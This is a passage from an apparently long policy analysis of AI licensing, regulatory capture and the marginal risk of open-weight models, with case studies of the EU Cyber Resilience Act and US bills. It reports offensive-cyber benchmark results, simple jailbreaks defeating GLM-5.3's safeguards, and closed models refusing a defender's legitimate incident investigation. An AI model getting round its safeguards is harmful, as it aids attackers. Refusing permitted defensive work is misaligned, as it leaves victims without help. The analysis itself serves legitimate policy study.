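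Other critics expected the rules to keep out competitors. Zuckerberg himself had told the Senate in April 2018 that a company with Facebook's resources could easily comply with regulations that a start-up might find difficult. Three years later he proposed that platforms should keep their protection from lawsuits over users' posts only if they had adequate systems for finding and removing unlawful content. Facebook already employed tens of thousands of people on safety and security, and the campaign group Fight for the Future said the change would strengthen the company's monopoly. Zuckerberg had suggested that the standard could vary with a platform's size, much as AI companies now point to their exemptions for start-ups.

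Compliance costs can explain Facebook's change of position without any hidden plan. Before the GDPR, the company resisted because it faced the cost of complying. Once it had paid for the lawyers and software, similar laws elsewhere would cost it relatively little, while competitors that had never operated in Europe would have to start from scratch. An AI company that already tests and audits its models is in much the same position. Congress did not pass Zuckerberg's proposal, so nobody can say whether the size adjustment would have protected small platforms.

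### Open source in the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in September 2022 to make sellers of connected devices and software responsible for their products' security. The draft exempted open-source software developed outside a "commercial activity", but it counted charging for technical support as commercial. Many projects that give their software away fund their work by selling support or taking money from companies. The Python Software Foundation, a nonprofit that distributes the programming language Python, feared it might be held responsible for products that others built with its code.

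In April 2023 thirteen organisations, including the Eclipse Foundation and Linux Foundation Europe, warned in an open letter that the draft would have a "chilling effect" on open-source software. The European Parliament's industry committee backed its version that July by 61 votes to 1, with 10 abstentions. ITPro's *What's the EU's problem with open source?* called the vote a sign of lawmakers' "apparent disregard" for the developers' concerns. But by the end of the year negotiators had agreed on changes, which ITPro later called a reprieve.

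The final law, adopted in October 2024, divides responsibility according to what people do with the software. It also creates a legal category, the "open-source software steward", for organisations that support the long-term development of particular open-source software intended for commercial use but do not sell it themselves.

| Role | Example | Main duties | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor | A volunteer who sends a correction to someone else's project | None | None |
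| Steward | A foundation that maintains widely used free software | Have a security policy, cooperate with authorities, and report attacks on the software as far as it is involved in development | None |
| Manufacturer | A company that sells a router containing that software | Secure the whole product, check its open-source parts, provide updates and report attacks | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover |

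Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers who learn that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product have had to send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. This applies even to products that were already on sale. Small companies cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline. Most other duties start in December 2027. As the law is worded, the stewards' duties, including reporting, also start then.

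After less than three months, it is too early to judge the burden. Volunteers may still feel it indirectly, because a manufacturer with 24 hours to send a warning will probably want answers from whoever wrote the faulty code, though the law does not require volunteers to give them. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component must report it to the maintainer and share any fix it has developed.

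For AI, the steward category could answer the complaint that a volunteer project has nobody to sign a license application. A foundation could publish a safety policy and report what it learned, while companies selling products based on its model would take on the heavier duties. The EU AI Act's exemption for open models partly resembles this arrangement.

An AI version of the steward rule could protect people from careless companies, but it would work less well against deliberate misuse. A router maker is an identifiable business that authorities can fine, and its customers want the security update. Someone who downloads a model to plan a cyberattack sells no product and will not install a safeguard, so no manufacturer can take on the duty that the foundation has been spared. The state would still have to decide what to do about models that are dangerous in the hands of criminals.

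### Intent, effect and timing

Large companies had not asked for the burdens that the encryption rules and the GDPR put on small developers. If an AI licence imposed similar burdens, that would not prove capture without evidence of intent. Keeping lobbyists away from a bill would not be enough to protect small developers, because officials who care only about security or privacy can still write conditions that suit a company with a legal department and a closed product.

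Rules that burdened small developers were much easier to fix before they became law. Open-source groups got the Cyber Resilience Act changed in little more than a year, and no foundation ever had to comply with the original draft. Encryption developers waited almost nine years after the release of PGP for the 2000 rule. The GDPR partially exempted organisations with fewer than 250 employees from record-keeping, but the Commission did not propose widening the exemption until 2025, seven years after the law took effect.

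The open-source groups could name the clause that caused the trouble, and legislators could move the duty to manufacturers without giving up the law's purpose. AI developers may not have that advantage. Similar amendments to the AI bills now before Congress probably have the best chance if they are procedural, such as a firm deadline for decisions or a clear statement that a developer's duties end when it publishes an approved model. An exemption for open weights would be harder to win, because legislators would first have to believe that releasing the most capable models adds little danger.

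## Whether a licence would reduce the risks of open release

Researchers use the term "marginal risk" for the danger that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Even a dangerous model may add little if criminals already have something as good. If the marginal risk is high and a licence could lower it, strict conditions on open weights are easier to defend against the charge of capture. If it is low, the conditions would mainly protect the companies that sell access to closed models.

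### Measuring the added danger

In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*:

1. Say who might misuse open models, and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without them.
3. Identify the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences.
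5. Work out how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

An open model that can write fraudulent emails adds little risk if fraudsters already write well enough and spam filters stop most of what they send. Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier research on misuse had not compared open models with what people could already do and what existing defences could stop, so it could not show how much danger the models added.

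NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, took the same approach in its July 2024 report. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights at that time or to rule out restrictions permanently. It advised the government not to restrict them yet, but to keep collecting evidence and be ready to act. The finding applied to the models of 2024, and those of late 2026 are far more capable.

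OpenAI made a comparison of this kind before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes training versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, since somebody else might try. These versions did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "high" level of danger. They may have been slightly better at biology than other open models, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

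Small increases in risk from successive open releases can add up to a large one. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks in July, and K3.1 Pro solved 81% in October. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7%. K3.1 Pro was therefore a large improvement on K3 but added almost nothing to what DeepSeek's users could do. A regulator that looked only at marginal risk might block the first model to reach a dangerous level and approve every later one.

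### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models in months, by finding an earlier closed model that performs about as well as the open one and comparing their release dates. The British government's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. It gave models 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each, and a simulated attack on a company network. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from almost seven months earlier on the simulated attack. Through most of 2025 the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months.

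Other estimates cover general ability. In May, CAISI (2026), the US testing body, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2's overall ability matched that of a closed model from six months earlier. The research group Epoch AI estimated an average gap of four months since January, and in October Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* updated Epoch AI's figure for hacking. The most recent estimate is in UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December.

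| Source and date | Open model | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January | General | 4 on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
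| UK AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Attacks on simulated networks | About 4 |

The choice of test explains some of the differences between estimates of how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train models for a public test, deliberately or by accident. Z.ai, for example, claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%.

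Open models can also become more dangerous while staying the same number of months behind closed ones. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the British institute had seen. In July the institute could not say whether open models would make similar jumps. By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model, performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. The gap was about the same as before, but anyone could now download a much more capable model.

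### Tests of Kimi K3 and later models

Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, so governments could test it before anyone downloaded it. UK AISI and CAISI released their joint results on 23 July (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). One test used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, but never gained full control of the target. The best closed models gained full control for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

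The joint team also ran a simulated attack on a company, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The simulated network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so success shows only that a model can attack a small, weakly defended company. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security firm Irregular, similarly found Kimi K3 more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long attacks, though Kimi K3 had no verified successes on the firm's hardest tasks.

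Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's best result for an open model. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI safety institute found GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code to be more than double its predecessor's.

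These tests probably understate the practical difference between open and closed models. The joint team switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but a criminal using the public versions would face those safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time and never worked against protected Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, so another tester should repeat the comparison. But a criminal would plausibly prefer an open model that is six months behind to a better one that refuses to help.

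Price matters too. UK AISI estimated that one attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was the least capable of the three, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

### What the tests show about biology

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 did not cover biology, where the published evidence on open models is thinner. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test is better evidence of the model's willingness to answer than of how much it would help somebody make a weapon.

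UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that leading models now outperform PhD-level experts on some questions in chemistry and biology. Laboratory work is harder than answering questions, though, because an amateur also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Experiments in which some novices attempt laboratory tasks with a model and others without one are better evidence of marginal risk. For an open release, the comparison group should have the best open model already available, since comparison with a group that has only a search engine would overstate the risk the new model adds.

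The second International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published in February 2026, noted that several companies had strengthened safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons. Such a result is not evidence that the danger exists, but an open developer has to decide how to respond to it before publishing a model.

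### Attackers, defenders and the models they need

Signatories of the July 2026 open letter argued that defenders need models they control. The attack on Hugging Face that month is their best evidence. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) reports that when Hugging Face investigated the break-in, Claude Opus and Fable refused much of the work because their safeguards treated studying an attack like launching one. The company turned to a compressed version of GLM-5.2, which helped it work out what had happened.

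Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) discusses an attack by OpenAI's closed models, which were running with some of their safeguards reduced for a test. It concludes that restrictions on commercial models had left the victim with weaker tools than the attacker. It says security testers have the same problem even when a client has authorised their work in writing. Its preferred remedy is tiered access, in which users who prove their identity and accept responsibility get a less restricted model.

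Tiered access can work for defenders a company chooses. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to trusted organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Hugging Face's experience shows that a defender who needs help urgently may not get it from a closed model. The incident is good evidence that defenders sometimes need open models, but weaker evidence that they need the newest ones, because GLM-5.2 was well behind the frontier.

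People also disagree about whether attackers or defenders move faster. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Papadatos says a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, which a hospital cannot do.

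An experiment at Epoch AI supports Papadatos's point about speed. Software projects often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 could use such fixes to build working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. The obvious defence is to deliver updates sooner. A software company can do that in days or weeks once it changes its release process, and the fix protects every user who installs it, whichever model the attacker has.

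Biology has no equivalent of a software update. When Anthropic declined to sign the letter, Amodei said he worried that a capable model might let somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. Anthropic's example is Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID-19 vaccine programme. The time needed for defence is well documented, but it is much less certain that a model could make the attack quick and easy, since the attacker would still have to succeed in a laboratory.

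The pre-release tests Amodei proposes can measure a model's capabilities, but how well society would cope also depends on vaccines, hospitals and the companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA. A regulator would need evidence about those as well.

### Models outside a licence's reach

A US licence would not bind the companies that make the strongest open models, because Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek are Chinese. It also could not recall the weights they have already published. Congress could forbid American websites and cloud companies to host an unlicensed model, but criminals could download a copy from a foreign site.

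Running a copy of a large model is harder than downloading one. Kimi K3.1 Pro has almost 3 trillion weights and needs far more hardware than most people own, so some criminals would have to rent computers from companies that could check on their customers. That obstacle would not last long, since Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the frontier within a year.

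Supporters of a licence have three main replies. The first is to make testing international. Amodei thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because a pandemic would threaten it too. A little evidence suggests that Chinese developers would accept limits. Moonshot removed hacking-related material from K3.1 Pro's training, which cut the model's score on Moonshot's own test from 90.5% to 81%. The reduction is small, and the figures don't show how easily a user could train the missing skill back in. Moonshot also offered the model as a service on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Twelve days would be enough for a preliminary test like the one in July, but probably not for a careful study of biology.

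The second reply is to control chips. Advanced chips are scarce and officials can trace them, so Mishcon de Reya considers limits on computing power the only ones that governments can realistically enforce. These limits affect foreign developers without requiring their consent, but developers can evade them. Constantin reports that the White House accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips. If the accusation is right, the controls did not stop Moonshot from building a model close to the frontier, though they may have delayed it or made it more expensive.

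The third reply is that delay is useful even if dangerous models eventually spread. UK AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. In the about four months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, defenders found thousands of flaws, though finding a flaw is only the first step towards fixing it.

A licence delays attackers less if another developer publishes an equally capable model in the meantime. Suppose an open model would lead to 20 extra serious attacks a month until defenders fixed the flaws it can exploit, which they would finish doing a year from now. Releasing it today would lead to 240 attacks, and a six-month delay would prevent 120 of them. If a foreign developer published an equal model after two months, the delay would prevent only 40. If such a model were already available, the delay would prevent none.

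A licence on closed models might slow open ones indirectly, because developers cannot distil a closed model until it is released. Delaying that release would therefore give defenders more time, and the delay would first affect the companies that critics accuse of wanting the licence.

### Which findings would favour a gate

| What researchers would need to find out | A gate on release looks better if | Defences elsewhere look better if |
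|---|---|---|
| What the model adds | Novices do far more harm with it than with the best existing open model | They do about the same |
| Who else could publish an equal model | Only developers who need the licence, for many months | A developer beyond its reach, within weeks |
| How quickly defenders can respond | They need years, as they might with a new virus | They can deliver a fix in days or weeks |
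| What a test before release can predict | It reveals most of what modified copies will later do | Users soon bring out dangerous abilities that it missed |

For hacking, the evidence from late 2026 mostly favours defences other than licensing, such as faster updates and better access to capable models for defenders. Several Chinese developers have published strong models within months of one another, so blocking an American model no better than theirs would prevent few attacks. A licence requirement would be more useful if an American developer wanted to publish a model much more capable than any other open one.

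The case for requiring a licence before open release is stronger in biology, because defence is slow and a single successful attack could kill a great many people. The case still depends on evidence that open models give novices substantial practical help, and on Chinese developers facing similar tests. Screening DNA orders and preparing vaccines would reduce the danger from every model, including those already released.

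Neither case supports a licence condition that applies to weights merely because they are open. If a regulator blocked American open models while equally capable Chinese ones could still be downloaded, the public would gain very little safety, and sellers of closed models would face fewer domestic competitors.

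## Whether a licensing agency can be protected from capture

A licensing agency would have to judge how dangerous each model is, using evidence mostly from the companies it regulates. Even if the law treated every developer fairly at first, the agency could come to favour incumbents over time, as Senator Hawley feared in 2023.

In a 1991 paper, *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole explained how an agency can be captured. In their model, a company knows its own costs, an agency sometimes discovers them, and the legislature knows only what the agency reports. Officials can hide evidence but cannot invent it, so the company can pay them only to stay silent, and it will pay up to what their silence is worth to it. The legislature can respond by rewarding officials who report what they find, or by reducing what the company gains when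 they stay silent.

Laffont and Tirole's reasoning about public utilities also applies to safety tests. Suppose hiding a bad result is worth $40 million to an AI company. It can't hand over cash, so it offers favours such as a well-paid job later, and each dollar of benefit to the official costs the company four. The official could still gain up to $10 million, which no civil service bonus will match. The legislature therefore has to make favours harder to deliver or results harder to hide. It could also make hiding a result less valuable, for instance by letting a company fix the fault and reapply within weeks.

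Honest officials would block a competitor's dangerous model, so an incumbent that wants it blocked doesn't need to corrupt anyone. Its influence matters more when officials have evidence that its own model is dangerous or that a competitor's open model is safe.

### Dependence on companies for information

An agency that can't test a model has to rely on what the developer tells it. CAISI, the government's testing centre, has a budget of about $15 million a year. The June 2026 draft that later became the FRONTIER Act would have raised this to $100 million and let CAISI pay specialists above the normal federal scale, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). That would help a great deal, though $100 million is only a tenth of the yearly research spending at which Anthropic's framework counts a developer as large.

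The Office of Rep. Obernolte notes that the draft authorised this money for only three years, and Congress often provides less than it authorises. The draft would also have let CAISI collect additional fees. Fees can protect an agency from budget cuts, but officials may not want to upset the companies that pay the fees. A levy that Congress fixed in advance would be safer than a fee for each application.

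Employees can tell an agency what their company leaves out. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July version of the FRONTIER Act, praises the June draft's whistleblower protections, which covered the whole industry and which employees could not sign away. The July bill dropped them. It still let anyone report an incident confidentially, but it did not protect the job of an employee who did so.

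Companies can also give an agency too much information, as Wagner argued in her 2010 article on information capture. American courts can overturn a rule if the agency ignored a significant comment, and a company that doesn't raise a point in its comments may be unable to raise it in court. Its lawyers therefore raise every point they can. Officials spend months on technical details, consumer groups with small staffs give up, and the agency ends up hearing mostly from industry, even if nobody acts with bad intent.

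Tran and colleagues found little sign of this in public comments on AI, but licence applications could be more vulnerable because outsiders would probably not see most of the file. The agency could limit the length of applications and require test data in a standard format, but a shorter application gives a company more choice about what to leave out. Judicial review, a common safeguard against unfair officials, may add to the paperwork because an agency that expects a lawsuit will want more documents from every applicant. Small developers would find the extra paperwork hardest to handle.

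### Staff who move to the companies

The evidence on officials who later work for industry is mixed. A 2018 study of the US patent office by Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. But a 2015 study of Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers by Ed deHaan and colleagues found that those who later joined law firms defending clients against the agency had mostly been tougher in enforcement. The prospect of an industry job may lead officials to favor a potential employer, or to enforce rules more strictly to impress one.

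The usual safeguard is a cooling-off period, during which former officials cannot work for companies they regulated. Anthropic suggests one for independent evaluators. AI skills go out of date quickly, so a two-year ban could discourage the best specialists from joining the agency. The government could pay them during the ban, but if 20 people earning $300,000 each left every year, paying them for one year would cost $6 million, or 40% of CAISI's current budget.

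### Evaluators and the companies that pay them

Under Anthropic's October draft bill, an evaluator's pay could not depend on the result, but an evaluator that found too many problems could still lose the next contract. Anthropic's June framework suggested pooled or government funding. To guard against "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the most lenient evaluator, it also suggested that agencies could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and assign highly rated ones to developers at random in high-stakes cases.

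Good evidence for this approach comes from another industry. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment with 473 factories, Esther Duflo and colleagues changed the system for about half of them by assigning auditors at random, paying them from a central pool, and having a second team repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. The auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

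The approach may work less well for AI. The second team in Gujarat could measure a chimney again, but two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Random assignment also achieves little if only three organisations can do the work and all depend on the same companies for access to models.

Government testers would avoid the problem of fees, and Anthropic thinks they could eventually replace independent evaluators. But government testers can also grow close to a company, especially if they work in its offices. A second group of testers could repeat some of their work, though this would require more specialists, who are scarce.

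### Standards that come from the leading companies

OpenAI's blueprint relies on evaluations, reports and audits whose methods do not yet exist, as the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out in its review. A new agency under pressure to start work would probably borrow methods from companies that already have large testing teams. Those methods might be the best available, but they would suit the companies' products and could be designed for models that the developer hosts.

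Legislators also borrow ideas. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called independent monitors inside companies one of the most promising suggestions. The piece appeared in September, the same month that Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies. Schiff, who sponsors the MONITOR Act, was glad that the biggest companies were "clamoring for regulation". A monitoring requirement would be easier for Anthropic to meet than for a company that had never let outsiders in, though that doesn't make it a bad idea.

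One safeguard is to give outside groups a say in the standards. In 1991 Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed giving public-interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat in negotiations, and the same right to take companies to court. For AI, consumer groups and open-source developers could have seats. But it's hard to say who should represent open source. Nvidia and Meta can afford full-time representatives, while a volunteer project may not be able to send anyone, and the companies' interests differ from the volunteers'.

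Expiry dates are another safeguard. If a standard lapses after two years, officials have to justify it again. If the whole law lapses after nine years, as Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes, Congress has to justify it again too. A provision that mainly protects incumbents would be easier to remove when it came up for renewal. But the companies with the most lobbyists would also have the best chance of shaping the replacement, and a useful law might lapse because Congress was busy with other matters.

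### Political favour

The three frontier AI bills before Congress would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose Secretary the President can dismiss at any time. A company could therefore lose its approval because it had offended the White House, or keep it because it had friends there. A commission whose members serve fixed terms would be more independent, but not completely independent. President Trump dismissed two FTC commissioners in March 2025 without citing any of the reasons the law required.

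Anthropic's June framework proposes several limits on officials' discretion, including equal treatment, court enforcement and a fixed list of violations. It also suggests fast-track judicial review for developers challenging a decision.

These limits would help, but an agency that can act only on listed dangers may be powerless against one nobody thought to include. Judges may be reluctant to second-guess officials who cite national security. Small developers may run out of money before a court decides, and a large company that needs approval for its next model may prefer not to sue over the current one.

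Another way to limit political favouritism is to let more than one authority enforce the law. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have let state attorneys general receive reports and seek civil penalties, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). If a federal official ignored a favoured company's violations, a state could still act. State attorneys general have political ambitions too, but they are unlikely to all favour the same company.

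### Competing private regulators

Congress could also avoid creating a single powerful agency by requiring AI companies to hire private regulators, which would compete for the companies' business under government supervision. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to study how the government should pay these regulators. In the model, each regulator decides whether to invest in good tests. AI companies observe that choice and then decide whether to develop their systems safely or cut corners to finish sooner.

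Bova and colleagues use the term "bounty" for paying regulators only when they catch unsafe companies. This works badly because, if good tests lead every company to behave safely, regulators catch nobody and have no money to pay for the tests. Under what Bova and colleagues call "vigilant incentives", the government pays regulators unless it finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have detected.

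Suppose the government pays $2 million for each company a regulator oversees, and good testing costs $1 million. Under a bounty, a good regulator whose companies all behave loses $1 million, while one that does no testing loses nothing. Under vigilant incentives, the good regulator keeps $1 million. The careless one keeps the whole $2 million unless the government catches its mistake. If the chance of this is 25%, the careless regulator expects to keep $1.5 million and does better than the good one. At 75% it expects only $500,000. Good testing pays if

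*chance of catching a missed fault × payment > cost of good testing*

The government therefore still needs people who can recognise a bad test. Bova and colleagues make the same point, although in their model private regulators balance risk against overregulation much better than direct government regulation does. The model assigns companies to regulators, so it can't show what would happen if companies looked for the most lenient one.

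Ball's 2025 proposal for private governance would make certification voluntary, so developers could publish models without it. Private bodies authorised by the government would certify developers that met a higher standard of care, and certified developers would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. The bodies could also pass safety information between companies, which might otherwise worry that sharing it would violate antitrust law.

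An open-weight developer might still feel pressure to join, because strangers can misuse its model in ways it can't prevent. But certification could require the developer to monitor how its model is used, which it often can't do. Ball acknowledges this problem in a footnote and says the solution is unclear. If the certifying bodies couldn't agree on a standard for open models, the protection would go mainly to closed developers.

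### Liability, or rules for particular uses

Another alternative is to make companies disclose their risks and let injured people sue. Ball's draft law, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, combined transparency with ordinary liability and a three-year "learning period" to avoid a patchwork of precautionary rules. In October 2026, a House Democrat released a draft bill that would make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

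Courts may be harder to capture than a licensing agency, because a company can't build a relationship with a jury over ten years as it can with an agency. But courts usually act after the damage is done, and making developers liable for modified copies of their models could discourage open release as much as requiring a licence.

Rules on how AI is used would leave existing regulators in charge of it in hospitals, banks and other settings. That approach would suit open developers, and a company would have to influence several agencies to get the same advantage everywhere. Ball warns that such rules can easily become burdensome and are not enough on their own. A regulator that oversees how hospitals use a model has no control over a criminal using the same weights.

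### A licence that open developers could obtain

If Congress wanted a licence anyway, it could design one that ended at publication. The procedure might look like this:

1. The developer gives government testers the weights before release, and the testers try to remove the safeguards, as a criminal would.
2. They test for a short list of severe dangers and compare the results with the best open model already available.
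3. They have 30 days. If they miss the deadline, the developer may publish unless a court grants an extension.
4. If they find a serious added danger, the agency gives its reasons and the developer may ask another laboratory to repeat the test.
5. The developer can appeal to a court, which has a deadline of its own.
6. After publication, the developer reports new dangers that it learns about but has no duty to monitor or recall copies.

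In the earlier example of four start-ups, a five-month wait accounted for $5 million of each one's $20 million in costs. If the deadline cut the wait to one month, the total would fall to $16 million. Start-up B would go from an expected loss of $1 million to an expected profit of $3 million. Start-up C's expected profit, assuming the regulator refuses one application in four, would rise from $250,000 to $4.25 million.

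Non-profits could have their models tested free on government computers. This rule would need a spending limit, since OpenAI began as a non-profit. Requiring the agency to get a court order for extra review time is a compromise between automatic approval and open-ended delay, though a study of biological risk might need several extensions.

Some people would object even to this licence, including those who think nobody should need permission to publish research and those who, like Howard, fear giving a small board control over a powerful technology. A volunteer project would still need someone to apply, although a foundation could do so on its behalf. An open model might still fail where an identical hosted one passed. Supporters of stricter rules would object that the test could miss a danger that users discovered after release. American developers would still have to wait for a licence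 while foreign ones published.

### The SAFE AI Act, provision by provision

The SAFE AI Act is a useful test of these safeguards because it would give the government more direct control than the other two bills would. The table is based on Hashim and colleagues' summary of the December draft and the announcement by Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office of the November outline.

| Provision | How it could limit capture | Remaining weakness |
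|---|---|---|
| Government evaluators work inside AI companies | They don't depend on fees from those companies | They may grow close to the staff or hope to join them |
| Models must meet federal standards | Companies can't set their own pass mark | Officials may borrow the leading companies' methods |
| The Commerce Secretary can block unacceptably dangerous models | A company can't ignore a bad result | The wording leaves room for political favour |
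| Emergency orders can stop a model | The threshold is a "serious and immediate danger" | The power starts almost at once, while most of the bill takes effect after 18 months |
| CAISI can limit how fast capabilities grow | No company can gain by ignoring the limit | CAISI could give some companies an advantage over others |
| Developers are liable for models' unintended actions | Victims can sue even if the agency does nothing | Open developers may face claims over modified copies |
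| States can adopt stronger laws | A captured federal agency can't block state action | Small developers may have to follow several sets of rules |

The bill does best on evaluators' pay and on leaving other ways to hold companies to account if the agency fails. It does less to limit officials' discretion. The sponsors promise due process, but neither their announcement nor Hashim and colleagues' summary mentions a deadline for decisions, cooling-off periods, an expiry date or free testing for non-profits. Congress could add all of these without weakening the safety standards. It could also give developers an expedited hearing and put the burden of proof on the government, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act did.

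The limits on growth may be the hardest part to protect. Suppose the leading company's model scores 100 on some measure of capability and a newcomer's scores 60. If both improve by the maximum of 20% a year, they will score 144 and 86.4 after two years, and the gap between them will have grown from 40 points to 57.6. CAISI could give the newcomer a looser limit, but it would then be deciding how quickly each company could catch up. The bill would be safer if Congress wrote the exception itself, for example by applying the limits only to models more capable than any already on the market.
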